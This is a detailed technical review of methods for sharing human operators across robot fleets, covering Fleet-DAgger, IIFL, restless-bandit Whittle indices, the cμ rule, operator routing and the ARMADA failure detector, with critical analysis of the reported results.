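Hoque and colleagues tested the methods with 100 robots and ten operators over 10,000 steps, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The three tasks were walking with a two-legged humanoid robot, walking with a four-legged ANYmal robot, and manipulating a cube with a four-fingered Allegro hand. Falling over or dropping the cube was a constraint violation, and a hard reset took five steps. The operators were also simulated, using policies that had already mastered each task.

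C.U.R. was compared with four other methods. In one, operators only reset the robots and never corrected them, but the policy received extra demonstrations beforehand, equal to the operator time C.U.R. used. Another scored robots at random, with a threshold set to match C.U.R.'s total operator time. Fleet-EnsembleDAgger ranked uncertain robots first, in order of uncertainty, then robots that had violated a constraint. Fleet-ThriftyDAgger was tested only on the hand task, because its critic needs a goal to predict.

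The fleet had more task completions with C.U.R. than with any other method, on all three tasks and throughout the run, and its return on human effort was also higher. Hoque and colleagues report that the largest advantage was 8.8 times, but they don't name the task or the method compared. The other methods included one closely related to C.U.R. and one whose policy never improved during the run, so this figure doesn't show how much C.U.R. gained over the best alternative.

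C.U.R. also needed fewer hard resets on the walking tasks, but it needed more on the hand task, where its return exceeded that of the other methods by a smaller margin. The researchers suspect that the hand task was too hard to learn in the time available, so prompt resets just gave the robots more chances to drop the cube.

The safety critic, which supplies the violation probability, started with few examples of violations. To train it, Hoque and colleagues ran the initial policy for about 20,000 steps per task and recorded 376 falls by the humanoid, 63 by the ANYmal and 47 cubes dropped by the hand. Because these examples were so rare, the researchers raised the share of violations in every training batch to a quarter, up from one in 425 for the hand. This makes it easier for a critic to detect danger, but it can also inflate the estimates and make them poorly calibrated. The goal critic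 in Fleet-ThriftyDAgger had more examples to learn from, with 489 successes recorded while a simulated operator was in control. Both critics continued training during the runs.

The researchers also removed parts of C.U.R. to see which mattered. The full version completed the most tasks on all three problems and finished with the highest return. Early in the hand task, however, ranking by uncertainty alone gave a much higher return than the full version. It completed very few tasks, but it requested so little human time that the ratio was still high. Return alone can therefore be a misleading way to choose between fleets.

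### What the robots had learned

Completed tasks during a run include those in which an operator helped. To measure what the robots had learned, Hoque and colleagues then ran each fleet for another 10,000 steps in which the operators did nothing but hard resets. The first three columns of figures give the tasks completed:

| Method used in training | Humanoid | ANYmal | Hand | Hard resets, hand |
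|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0 | 33 | 70 | 523 |
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 | 2,954 |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 | 257 | 3,032 | 1,765 |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | – | – | 4,296 | 1,398 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 | 2,344 |
| Simulated operators in control | 894 | 293 | 21,609 | 1,202 |

On the hand task, the policy trained under random allocation did best, with 22% more successes than the one trained with C.U.R. That gap is several times the spread between runs, although there were only three. On the humanoid, C.U.R.'s lead over random allocation is smaller than the spread between runs. On the ANYmal, C.U.R. clearly beat random allocation, but Fleet-EnsembleDAgger completed just as many tasks, and C.U.R.'s advantage over it was fewer falls, 64 instead of 109. Careful ranking made the fleets more productive while operators were helping, but the evidence that it produces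 better-trained robots is weak.

One likely reason for the result on the hand is that operators spent their time differently under random allocation and C.U.R., although the total time was about the same. C.U.R. prioritizes hard resets for most of the run, and hard resets produce no training data. Under random allocation, operators may have spent more of their time steering. How much this trade-off matters depends on how the robots learn. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method, tested across 96 robots, that improves a shared policy using recorded attempts and their outcomes, without human corrections. In such a fleet, a hard reset does contribute to learning, because a robot that is running again produces new outcomes.

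The ranking is different for tasks completed per hard reset, shown in the last column of the table. Robots trained with Fleet-ThriftyDAgger completed 3.1 tasks per hard reset, compared with 2.6 for C.U.R. and 2.5 for random allocation. Where resets are expensive, a company might prefer the Fleet-ThriftyDAgger robots, which are slower but need fewer resets per task.

This follow-up test also involved almost no queueing. In the hand task, the robots trained under random allocation stood idle for 14,768 steps, or five per reset, so they hardly ever waited for an operator. Even the humanoids trained on demonstrations alone, which fell 11,925 times, kept the ten operators busy only 60% of the time and waited an average of a quarter of a step. With this many operators, the order in which they help robots can make little difference to waiting times.

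### From one operator to fifty

Hoque and colleagues repeated the C.U.R. simulations with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 operators for the 100 robots. In the walking tasks, the robots fell faster than a single operator could reset them, so the operator spent the whole run on hard resets and had no time for the corrections that would have taught the robots to fall less. This can happen whenever resets take precedence over teaching, which is a good reason for C.U.R. to leave fallen robots where they are during its opening phase.

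The robots completed more tasks with more operators, but the results with 25 and 50 operators were very similar. The return on human effort was highest with ten operators, and the researchers conclude that larger teams made unnecessary interventions. In the hand task, having five operators or fifty made no visible difference.

Lengthening the hard reset from one step to as many as 500 lowered the return and increased idle time. Ten robots per operator was the best of five ratios when a reset took five steps, but it is not a general rule, because a reset takes many more steps when someone has to cross a building to pick up a fallen robot.

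### Four arms and two people

The physical experiment used four robot arms in two laboratories about a kilometre apart. Four methods, not including Fleet-ThriftyDAgger, each ran for three trials of 250 steps, for a total of 12,000 pushes. C.U.R. again did best on completed tasks, return, hard resets and idle time, but by a small margin.

Hoque and colleagues give two reasons. The safety critic had to judge danger from camera images, which is harder than working from the exact positions available in simulation. The uncertainty measure also suits software operators better than people. If a cube has to move up and to the right, a person may push it up first one time and to the right first the next, and both are correct. A policy trained on this person's actions splits its probability evenly between the two pushes. It then looks as uncertain as a policy that has not learned which push is right,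 and the robot may request help it does not need. The simulated operators avoided this problem because they always chose the same action in the same situation.

The two people in this experiment were members of the research team, who knew the task and the system well. The gap between the methods might have been wider or narrower with ordinary employees, but such a change would have been hard to detect with four robots and three trials.

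### Operators who are neither identical nor instant

The model assumes that all operators are equally good, and it counts a step of help the same whoever gives it. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot ran into obstacles. Experts then guided the robot away from the trouble spot, but less experienced operators often sent it on unnecessary detours, which Fleet-DAgger's shared policy would also learn.

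One response is to choose the operator as well as the robot. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) presents a method that matches each failure to an operator based on what the failure requires and each person's abilities, record with earlier failures and current workload. It covers both remote and on-site operators. Fleet-DAgger doesn't need this matching because its operators are interchangeable.

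The assumption of instant switching is probably more damaging. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell calculated how many drones one person could supervise, with and without the time drones spend waiting for the operator. A drone may wait while the operator gets reoriented, deals with other drones, or has lost track of the situation and does not notice that it needs attention. Including these waits lowered the predicted number by up to 67%, mostly because of lost awareness. Even with highly automated drones that needed an operator only in exceptional cases, lost awareness lowered it by 36%. A 36% reduction would leave each operator with six or seven robots instead of ten.

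Slow switching would also make longer interventions worthwhile, as in the LazyDAgger calculation, so the best minimum might be well above five steps.

The operator may have to walk to a robot to do a hard reset. In *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell treat a single supervisor's rounds as a route through a network of robots that need help in person. The best robot to help next depends on where the supervisor is. A ranking that ignores distance could send an operator back and forth across a warehouse while nearer robots wait.

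Simulated operators also go wherever the software sends them, with no loss of performance. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues again report that real operators did no better when guided by a demonstrably better strategy for choosing robots. The gains from C.U.R. in simulation are therefore best read as what a ranking could achieve if people could follow it without any loss of performance.

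### IIFL: learning from operators who disagree

A year after Fleet-DAgger, members of the same laboratory dropped the assumption that all operators act alike. *IIFL* (Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning; Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) allows each operator to have an individual style, provided that everyone's actions are at least close to optimal.

Suppose a block has to get round an obstacle, and one operator pushes it clockwise and the other pushes it anticlockwise. A network trained to produce a single action for each situation averages the two and pushes the block straight into the obstacle. IIFL instead uses an energy-based model, a network that gives every possible action a number called its energy, which is low for actions operators would take. Both routes can have low energy, and the robot takes one of them.

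This requires a different measure of uncertainty. Two networks may rate both routes as equally good and still pick different ones, so disagreement between their chosen actions can be a false alarm. Datta and colleagues compare how the two networks rate all actions. Each network turns its energies into probabilities by making the probability of action a proportional to e^(−E(a)). The Jeffreys divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, then comes to

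D is the average of E₂ − E₁ over actions drawn from network 1, plus the average of E₁ − E₂ over actions drawn from network 2.

The constants that make each network's probabilities add up to 1 would be very slow to compute, but they cancel out. If both networks give the two routes the same energies, every difference is zero, so the uncertainty is zero too, whichever route each network picks.

The researchers tested IIFL on four arms with two people who deliberately went around the obstacle in opposite directions when both routes were equally long. In 150 steps, the arms completed an average of 36 tasks with IIFL and 7 with Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, and the return on human effort was 0.71 and 0.13, respectively. However, an energy-based policy trained only on the initial demonstrations completed 20 tasks. Much of the improvement therefore came from the type of policy and required no change in how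 operators were allocated.

A simulation with 100 robots isolates the effect of allocation better. The robots had to stack cubes, and the ten simulated operators belonged to four groups that each gripped the cube differently. The fleet stacked an average of 27 cubes with IIFL and none when the same type of policy received help at random. The return is exactly a hundredth of the average reward in every case, so it adds no information. The uncertainty threshold was zero, so all ten operators were presumably busy throughout, whatever the method.

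IIFL needs about a second to estimate the uncertainty of 100 robots, 340 times as long as the older method. That may be acceptable for pushing blocks, but it is slow for a robot about to drop something. IIFL ranks robots by uncertainty and then by constraint violations, so it would help the stuck robot D only if D's uncertainty rose. It also requires all operators to be nearly optimal, which excludes novices.

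Shen (2026), in *Diffusion Policy for Interactive Fleet Learning with Scalable Human Supervision*, later returned to the hand task with a newer type of policy. This diffusion policy refines random noise into an action and can represent several correct actions. Shen ranked the robots by the network's error in this refinement, as a sign of uncertainty. The diffusion policy succeeded more often than the simple network in the Fleet-DAgger software. Adjusting the threshold based on the outcomes of attempts also kept requests closer to the available budget.

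### Choosing robots whose problems differ

The most uncertain robots in a fleet may all be uncertain for the same reason. If ten robots meet the same unfamiliar box, ranking by uncertainty can send all ten operators to teach nearly the same thing. In *Fleet Supervisor Allocation*, Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2025) therefore choose the robots as a group. Their method also accounts for unreliable networks, which Fleet-DAgger does not.

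The web summary by Oguzhan A. (2024) gives the formula. Let M(j, i) be the value to robot i of helping robot j, which is high when the two are in similar states, and let c(j) be 1 if the connection to robot j works and 0 if it fails. The value of helping a group X is

f(X) = sum over all robots i of the largest c(j) × M(j, i) among the robots j in X.

For each robot in the fleet, only the most useful lesson in the group counts, so a second, similar lesson adds little. Mathematicians call a function with such diminishing returns submodular.

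An invented example shows the effect. Robots P and Q are in almost the same state, and R is in a different one. Helping P is worth 1.0 to P, 0.9 to Q and nothing to R. Helping Q is worth 0.9 to P, 1.0 to Q and nothing to R. Helping R is worth 0.8 to R and nothing to P or Q. With two operators and perfect connections, ranking robots by the value of help to the robot receiving it selects P and Q, for a total of 2.0. Helping P and R gives a total of 2.7. If the connection to P works only half the time, helping Q and R is the better choice.

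Trying every possible group would take far too long in a large fleet, so the software adds one robot at a time. It always picks the robot that increases the expected value most, and stops when it runs out of operators or the next increase is too small. It updates its estimates of the connections as it observes which ones work. The group's value is provably at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This guarantee covers only the formula above, not the return on human effort over a whole run.

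Akcin and colleagues simulated 100 robots on four tasks and several kinds of network, including one based on real 5G data. Their method had a higher return on human effort than any earlier method they tested, by a factor of up to 3.37. The advantage was greatest where connections were unstable, so some of it comes from not assigning operators to robots they cannot reach. A simpler ranking could also avoid such assignments by leaving out robots with poor connections.

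The method prioritizes robots by how much the fleet would learn from helping them, which can conflict with keeping robots running. If five robots jam in the same way, the fleet learns most of what it can from an operator helping one of them. Helping the other four would then add so little that the software may assign the remaining operators elsewhere or leave them idle, and those four robots stay jammed until the shared policy has learned how to free them.

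## Ranking by what a visit would gain: the restless bandit method

For most of a run, C.U.R. sends operators to fallen robots first, however long each one takes to fix. But while an operator spends five minutes on one robot, every other robot in the queue has to wait. Robots should therefore be ranked by how much loss a visit prevents per minute of the operator's time, which does not always put the robot in the worst trouble first.

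### Waiting cost divided by handling time

Suppose two robots are waiting for one operator. Robot X loses 4 units of value a minute and takes 1 minute to fix. Robot Y loses 10 units a minute and takes 5 minutes. If the operator helps X first, X is running again after 1 minute and Y after 6, so the total loss is 4 × 1 + 10 × 6 = 64. If the operator helps Y first, the total is 10 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 74. The operator should therefore help X first, even though Y loses value more than twice as fast.

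Helping X first delays Y by 1 minute and adds 10 units of waiting cost, while helping Y first delays X by 5 minutes and adds 20. Of any two robots, the operator should start with the one that has the higher ratio of waiting cost per minute to handling time, which is 4 for X and 2 for Y. The same ratio gives the best order for a longer queue, because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always lowers the total waiting cost. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where c is the waiting cost per minute and μ is the service rate, or 1 divided by the average handling time.

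*Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) explains that the rule gives the lowest possible total cost for one server and a fixed batch of jobs with known handling times. *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions under which the rule is still optimal when new requests keep arriving, as they do in a working fleet: each job's cost per minute must be constant, the operator must be able to interrupt one job for another, and handling times must follow an exponential distribution, so the time already spent on a job does not help predict how much remains.

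With two operators, the rule may no longer minimise the total loss. Suppose robots A and B each lose 1 unit a minute and take 1 minute to fix, while C loses 1.9 units a minute and takes 2 minutes. Under the rule, the operators fix A and B first, so C is fixed after 3 minutes and the total loss is 7.7 units. If one operator starts on C while the other fixes A and then B, all three are fixed after 2 minutes and the loss is 6.8 units. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) also treats the rule as optimal only for a single server, and separately analyses whether queues remain stable with several servers.

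### Costs that rise with waiting

Deadlines break the rule too. A delivery robot with a hot meal may lose nothing for ten minutes and then a lot. An older extension of the rule uses each job's current cost, so it gives the robot priority only once the meal is late. Li and colleagues use the expected future cost instead. For a request that has waited t minutes, their score is

μ × average of c(t + X),

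where c(t) is the cost per minute after t minutes of waiting and X is a random look-ahead time with an average of 1/(μ − λ). Here λ is the rate at which requests of that kind arrive.

If an operator can handle 20 meal requests an hour and 10 arrive, the average look-ahead is 6 minutes, and 6 minutes before the deadline the score already includes 37% of the penalty for being late. If 18 arrive, the average look-ahead is 30 minutes and the score at that same point includes 82% of the penalty, so a robot moves up the queue earlier when the operator is busier.

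In hundreds of simulated settings, this score had the lowest cost of the rules tested or tied for the lowest. Gurushankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LookAhead*, then studied one server handling two kinds of job, one with a constant cost and one with a cost that never falls. They proved that in this case the score does at least as well as any other rule that scores jobs only by kind and waiting time and never lowers a job's score as it waits. The score can be wrong when more than one kind of job has a rising cost. For example, if two kinds have the same handling times and the same steadily rising cost, the server should take jobs in order of arrival, but the score favours the more common kind.

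### Robots that change while nobody is helping

In all these rules, a job waits until somebody serves it. A running robot, however, may finish without help or get stuck, and an operator can step in before either happens. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh et al., 2021) therefore models the fleet as a restless bandit.

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler has to choose which of several machines to play. In the classical problem, a machine changes only when somebody plays it, and the Gittins index gives an exact solution. In a restless bandit, the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them. Finding the best policy is then PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long that takes.

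Dahiya and colleagues use the example of delivery robots in a city. Each robot must pass a series of waypoints and is either running normally or in a fault, such as a wheel stuck in a pothole. At every time step, it may move to the next waypoint, switch between running and fault, or stay as it is. The probability of each outcome depends on the waypoint and on whether an operator is helping. A robot in a fault stays in it until an operator helps, and the help may take several steps to work. The simulations assign a penalty of 2 units per step to a running robot until it reaches its goal and 4 to a robot in a fault, and help adds 0.75.

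### A price for the operator's time

The robots are linked only because they share a limited number of operators. In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed replacing the fixed limit on operators with a penalty. Every robot can have help at any time, but each step of help incurs a penalty w. The best plan for one robot then no longer depends on the others.

Let V(s) be the lowest expected future cost of a robot in state s, given this charge. The software has two options:

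help = cost of this step with help + w + γ × average V of the next state, with help

leave = cost of this step without help + γ × average V of the next state, without help

The simulations use a discount factor γ of 0.99. The Whittle index of a state is the charge for helping the robot, or equivalently the payment for leaving it alone, that makes the two options equally good. It therefore measures the value of spending one step of the operator's time on that robot.

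The index is easy to calculate for a robot in a fault at its last waypoint. If nobody ever helps, it costs 4 per step forever, which adds up to 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400. Suppose each step of help gets it to its goal with probability p. Helping for one step costs 4.75 + w, and with probability 1 − p the robot is still stuck afterwards. The two options cost the same when

4.75 + w + 0.99 × (1 − p) × 400 = 400, so w = 396p − 0.75.

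A robot with p = 0.5 has an index of 197, and one with p = 0.1 has an index of 39. Doubling the second robot's waiting cost from 4 to 8 per step would raise its index only to 78. This is the same situation as with X and Y. The average handling time is 1/p steps, so apart from the small cost of help, the index is proportional to waiting cost divided by average handling time.

The index also depends on what happens after the visit. Suppose p is 0.5 and the robot is one waypoint earlier. When it runs alone, it moves on with probability 0.5 at each step and faults with probability 0.2. The index falls from 197 to 152 because the rescued robot may fault again and need more help. A robot running normally towards its last waypoint, with the same probabilities, has an index of 0.03, so an operator should help it only if no faulted robot is waiting. In this example, the index puts stuck robots first,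 as C.U.R. does, but it also ranks them by how quickly an operator can free them.

At each step, the software looks up every robot's index and sends operators to the M robots with the highest values, skipping any robot whose index is zero or negative. This restores the fixed limit of M operators, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

### When the index exists

The index makes sense only if each state has a single break-even charge. As the charge rises, the set of states in which a robot is best left alone should only grow. A problem with this property is called indexable.

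This can fail. Suppose a running robot is likely to fault, each fault takes ten steps to repair, and one step of help now may prevent a fault. Raising the charge per step by 1 adds 1 to the total charge for helping now and 10 to the total for a later repair, so a robot that was best left alone at a low charge may be worth helping at a higher one.

Dahiya and colleagues prove conditions that rule this out, and a company can check them separately for each robot and waypoint. In one kind of fault, the robot works properly but doesn't know how to proceed, and the operator can drive it to the next waypoint as easily as if it were running. Such robots are always indexable. In the other kind, the operator has to restore the robot before it can go on, for instance after it has lost track of its position. These robots meet the conditions if faults are not too likely and repairs are likely enough to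 work.

For one robot of the second kind, the paper gives a minimum chance of repair of 14.62% per step, but the formula gives about 20% for the probabilities listed there. The printed figure is correct if the robot's probability of moving on without help is 0.4 instead of 0.3.

The conditions are stricter than necessary. Of 1,000 randomly generated problems with γ = 0.99, 940 were indexable but only 452 met the conditions. With γ = 0.9, the figures were 999 and 700. A company whose robots don't meet them could therefore still check indexability numerically.

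### Speed and accuracy

An exact solution has to consider every combination of robot states. With seven waypoints, a robot has 15 possible states: running or in a fault at each waypoint, or finished. Four robots have about 50,000 combinations, and 25 robots have about 2.5 × 10²⁹. The index needs only 15 numbers per robot, or 375 for 25 robots, all calculated in advance. Adding a robot requires calculating only its own 15 numbers, and changing the number of operators requires no new calculation.

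Dahiya and colleagues compared the index with the optimal policy on 100 random problems with up to four robots and two operators, running each 100,000 times. The index's cost stayed within 1.13 times the optimum. The gap widened as the number of robots per operator grew, and the test did not go beyond four, so it is unknown how close the index comes to the optimum with ten or more.

For larger fleets of up to 25 robots, they compared the index with three simpler policies:

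- The benefit-maximising policy ranks robots by how much help would save if operators were free to help at every later step as well.
- The myopic policy tries every possible assignment for the next one or two steps and assumes that nobody gets help after that.
- The reactive policy helps only robots in a fault, and picks among them at random if there are too many.

The index had the lowest average cost per robot, followed by the benefit-maximising, myopic and reactive policies. The benefit-maximising policy uses the same calculation as the index but sets the charge to zero, so the gap between the two shows the benefit of charging for the operator's time. With nine robots and three operators, choosing whom to help took about 2 microseconds with the index, 5 microseconds with the benefit-maximising policy, 0.64 seconds with the one-step myopic policy and 62 seconds with the two-step version.

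The simulated robots were very unreliable. In cases where an operator could drive a robot past a fault, the chance of a fault was between 20% and 50% per time step. Fleet-DAgger's follow-up test showed that the order in which robots get help makes little difference when there are enough operators. The comparison also left out first come, first served, the rule a company is most likely to use already.

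### When the operator has to travel

An index scores each robot independently of the others, so it cannot account for an operator having to walk from one robot to the next. Ji and colleagues studied this problem with small farm robots that drive between rows of crops to measure plants. When fallen plants or dense weeds block a robot, somebody has to walk over and free it.

Their method gives each stuck robot a reward equal to the extra distance it is expected to cover if someone frees it. Each leg of the route carries a penalty equal to the walking time multiplied by a weight that reflects the price of labour. The software then looks for the route with the highest total reward minus total penalty. This is the profitable tour problem, which, unlike the travelling salesman problem, allows the route to leave out robots that are not worth the walk. The operator goes to the first robot on the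 route while the software keeps recalculating, because other robots continue to move and get stuck. The work is finished only when the last robot arrives, so the software also favours robots that have covered the least distance.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on five simulated fields, with ten trials per field. The table gives the average number of time steps until all the robots had finished, for the least reliable robots:

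| Rule for choosing the next robot | 4 robots | 6 robots | 9 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward minus walking cost | 1,272 | 1,190 | 1,050 |
| Furthest from its goal | 1,097 | 1,010 | 987 |
| Closest to the operator | 1,060 | 929 | 858 |
| Gittins index | 1,077 | 967 | 849 |
| Profitable tour | 1,043 | 906 | 816 |

The tour was fastest for every fleet size, but walking to the nearest stuck robot took only 2% to 5% longer. The worst rule subtracts a penalty for walking from the reward. The Gittins rule, which was much faster, in effect divides the same reward by the walking time. As with X and Y, the gain from a visit is useful for ranking only relative to the time the visit takes.

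Planning ahead with the tour left robots idle longer than the nearest-robot or Gittins rules did, because the operator sometimes passed over a nearby robot to save walking later. A company that pays for idle robots might prefer the simpler rules. Calculating a route took 2 milliseconds for four robots and 24 for nine, and the time rises steeply with fleet size. The model also counts only walking time and assumes that each robot is free as soon as the operator arrives.

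### Learning the ranking from an operator

Both methods need someone to specify how bad it is for a robot to be stuck and how likely the robot is to recover. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) avoid this in *Scaled Autonomy*. They learn a score from an operator's choices among four robots, few enough for a person to watch well, and then use it to choose among twelve.

They assume that each robot has a score that depends only on its own state, and that the operator picks robot i with probability

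e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all the robots.

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator picks them 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time. A neural network learns the scores that best explain the observed choices. The formula treats each choice as a comparison, so a robot the operator passed over may still need help, only less urgently. A simpler classifier, trained to separate the robots the operator helped from those left alone, would treat that robot as not needing help. In a test with a simulated operator whose true scores were known, the comparison method picked the right robot out of twelve 79% of the time, and the classifier did so 32% of the time.

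Twelve volunteers then tried the method in a video game in which robots had to reach a goal past hazards. Each volunteer first trained the robots by demonstration, then managed four robots, and then managed twelve both with and without the software. The software switched them every 15 time steps to the robot with the highest score. The robots did significantly better with the software (F(1,184) = 12.96, p < 0.001). On a seven-point scale, the volunteers' average rating of how easy it was to guide the robots was 2.9 without the software and 4.5 with it. Their average rating of their own success rose from 2.3 to 3.9 with the software, but after they saw their actual results, the ratings were 2.9 without it and 3.3 with it, and the difference was no longer significant. Retraining the robots on the volunteers' corrections produced no significant improvement.

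This result seems to conflict with the finding by Lewis and colleagues that operators did no better when software chose the robot for them. The reason may be that Swamy and colleagues fitted the ranking to each person. One volunteer's model gave high scores to robots near the goal, and another's to robots near health packs. In each case, the robots that volunteer had trained tended to fail in those places. The form of guidance also mattered, as users in a pilot found it confusing when the software only highlighted the suggested robot, and preferred automatic switching.

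The researchers also tried the method on small physical robots driving laps. The software learned from watching one of the researchers manage two robots, then chose among three, and the robots again did better than when the person chose. Because the only user already knew the system, this test shows only that the method can run on real hardware. A learned ranking also copies the operator's mistakes. If the operator tends to go to the most alarming robot and ignore how long the repair will take, the software will do the same with twelve robots.

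### Robots that never reach the front

Any fixed ranking can leave a robot at the bottom waiting indefinitely, a problem computer scientists call starvation. Suppose requests like X's keep arriving and take up 90% of the operator's time. If the operator interrupts Y's five-minute repair for each one, the repair takes 50 minutes on average, even if no other robot is waiting when it starts. If requests like X's take up all of the operator's time, Y may never be fixed.

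The Whittle index has the same weakness. A faulted robot stays in the same state until someone helps, so its index doesn't change while it waits. In the simulations, the other robots eventually reached their goals and freed the operators, but a fleet that works all day keeps producing new requests.

The usual remedy, ageing, is to raise a robot's priority as it waits. Gurushankar and colleagues describe a version in which priority starts at zero and grows in proportion to waiting time, faster for some kinds of job than others. If X's kind gains 4 points a minute and Y's kind gains 2, a robot of Y's kind that has waited ten minutes has 20 points. A robot of X's kind is ahead of it only after waiting more than five minutes, so new arrivals can't keep pushing it back forever.

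If waiting causes losses at a constant rate, and the other conditions of the cμ rule hold, leaving Y until last gives the lowest total loss, and ageing can only raise it. The company would be accepting a higher total so that no single customer waits all day. If the rate rises with time, for example because Y is blocking an aisle, ageing can lower the total, but the look-ahead score already raises Y's priority for that reason. In simulations by Li and colleagues, ageing never beat the look-ahead score and was often much worse.

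### What a fleet would have to know

Computing the Whittle index requires transition probabilities. For each waypoint, the company needs the chances that a running robot moves on or faults, with and without help, and the chances that help gets it out of a fault. That is up to six numbers per waypoint, or up to 42 for a robot with seven waypoints. Dahiya and colleagues suggest estimating them from recorded data.

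Estimating a reliable robot's fault rate takes a lot of data. If a robot faults on 1% of its passes through a waypoint, measuring that rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 passes. By then the company may have updated the robot's policy, which changes the rate. Records of how running robots behave with help are even scarcer, because operators seldom help a robot that has no problem. The critics in ThriftyDAgger and Recovery RL don't replace these records, because they predict what will happen under the robot's own policy, not what an operator's visit would change.

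Like Fleet-DAgger, the model assumes that all operators are equally good and switch robots without delay. It also assumes that robots change state independently, but a stuck delivery robot may block the pavement for the next one. A rainstorm can change every robot's probabilities at once, so indices calculated for dry weather may rank the robots incorrectly.

A company without this data can still use the simpler rule, which needs only two averages for each kind of request: how much a waiting robot loses per minute and how long an operator takes to resolve the request. Most request logs would show how long operators take. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* examines versions of the rule that start without knowing the service rates and estimate them as jobs are completed. The loss per minute is harder to obtain, because somebody has to decide how bad a late parcel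 is compared with a blocked aisle.

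## ARMADA and HELP: real robot arms that share operators while they learn

Most of the ranking methods described so far ran in simulation or on a few robots. The fleets of physical arms that laboratories built in 2025 and 2026 use simpler methods. Operators either help waiting robots first come, first served or decide for themselves which to help next. The designers concentrated on detecting failures without a person watching and on getting useful training data from each intervention.

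### How FLOAT detects a failure

The robots in *ARMADA* use a detector called FLOAT, which compares a robot's attempt with 50 human demonstrations of the same task. The robot's policy contains an image encoder, a network that turns each camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes have similar embeddings. FLOAT computes embeddings for the demonstrations in advance and for the current attempt as it happens.

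It then matches the attempt to each demonstration using optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Every frame of the attempt carries an equal share of a total weight of 1, and so does every frame of the demonstration. The cost of a match is

sum over all pairs of frames of (weight moved between them) × (difference between their embeddings).

The FLOAT index is the lowest matching cost among the 50 demonstrations. The paper gives cosine similarity as the difference between frames, but a cost has to increase as frames become less alike, so the intended measure is presumably 1 minus the similarity.

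Suppose a demonstration spends 20% of its frames grasping a mug and 80% carrying and hanging it. If a robot spends 60% of its frames grasping, only a third of those can match the demonstrated grasp. The rest, 40% of the total weight, must match frames of carrying or hanging. If mismatched frames differ by 0.5 and matched frames by 0, the index is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The index rises when a robot lingers, even if every image looks normal. This also causes false alarms. In one attempt, the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug and triggered a warning, but then hung it correctly.

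FLOAT sets the threshold using 30 attempts by the robot. It takes a high percentile, such as the 95th, of the index values from the successful attempts. During these attempts, it lowers the percentile after a missed failure and raises it after a false alarm. The paper describes these adjustments the other way round, which would make both errors more common. The threshold then stays fixed for the next 30 attempts. Somebody has to judge which attempts succeeded, and the researchers repeated the calibration in every round.

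FLOAT's balanced accuracy was nearly 95% across four tasks, over 20% better than STAC, the monitor for erratic behaviour in Sentinel. In a separate comparison on two of the tasks, FLOAT caught 98% of failures and raised no alarm in 91% of successes when the robot poured marbles. When the robot hung a mug, the figures were only 78% and 82%, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. Even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the average to only 93.7%, so the two sets of results probably come from different runs.

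### What happens after a request

When the FLOAT index crosses the threshold, the robot puts a request in a shared queue and waits. The software connects the robot with the earliest request to an idle operator, who steers it with a force-feedback hand controller. If only one operator is idle, the robot that asked first gets help, even if another is in more trouble. Ranking requests by the index would not reliably fix this, because a high index can come from a dropped mug or merely a slow grasp.

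Steering alone often isn't enough, for instance after a robot has tipped over a cup of marbles. *ARMADA* finds the latest moment when the index was at most a fifth of its current value. The arm returns to its position at that moment while a person puts the marbles back, and the operator then demonstrates what to do next. With ARMADA, people don't have to watch the robots, but somebody still has to be in the room for hard resets like this one.

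### What the fourfold improvement measures

The four tasks were pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. The robots attempted the tasks in three rounds, with retraining after each of the first two. The baseline was Sirius, an earlier method in which a person watches full time and training gives extra weight to that person's corrections.

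The abstract of *ARMADA* reports a more than fourfold increase in success rate and a more than twofold reduction in human intervention, with both figures comparing ARMADA's improvement to that of Sirius. ARMADA's success rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points, over four times the rise with Sirius. Its intervention rate fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA needed more intervention in the first round because of rewinding. Without rewinding, the success rate improved noticeably less, so part of the advantage over Sirius comes from better training data and does not depend on whether a person watches the robots.

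To test sharing, the researchers had three robots fold towels in different surroundings for three 20-minute rounds, apparently with one operator. The three robots produced more than twice as much correction data as a single robot, and their shared policy adapted faster to a fourth setting. The researchers count a busier operator as a success because they want corrections, but to a company that employs operators to keep robots running, the same result means higher utilisation. Three robots are too few to show how well first come, first served works when a long queue forms.

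### HELP: one person steers and another walks the floor

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system in which two people with different jobs look after twelve robots. The Teleoperator sits in one place with a virtual-reality headset and steers robots that need help. Learning to do this well can take weeks or months. To insert a test tube, for example, the Teleoperator has to slow down and lift the arm slightly so that the tube clears the rack. The Floor Operator walks among the robots, resets their scenes, and can press a key on a small wireless keyboard to stop a robot and notify the Teleoperator. The robot then waits until the Teleoperator connects.

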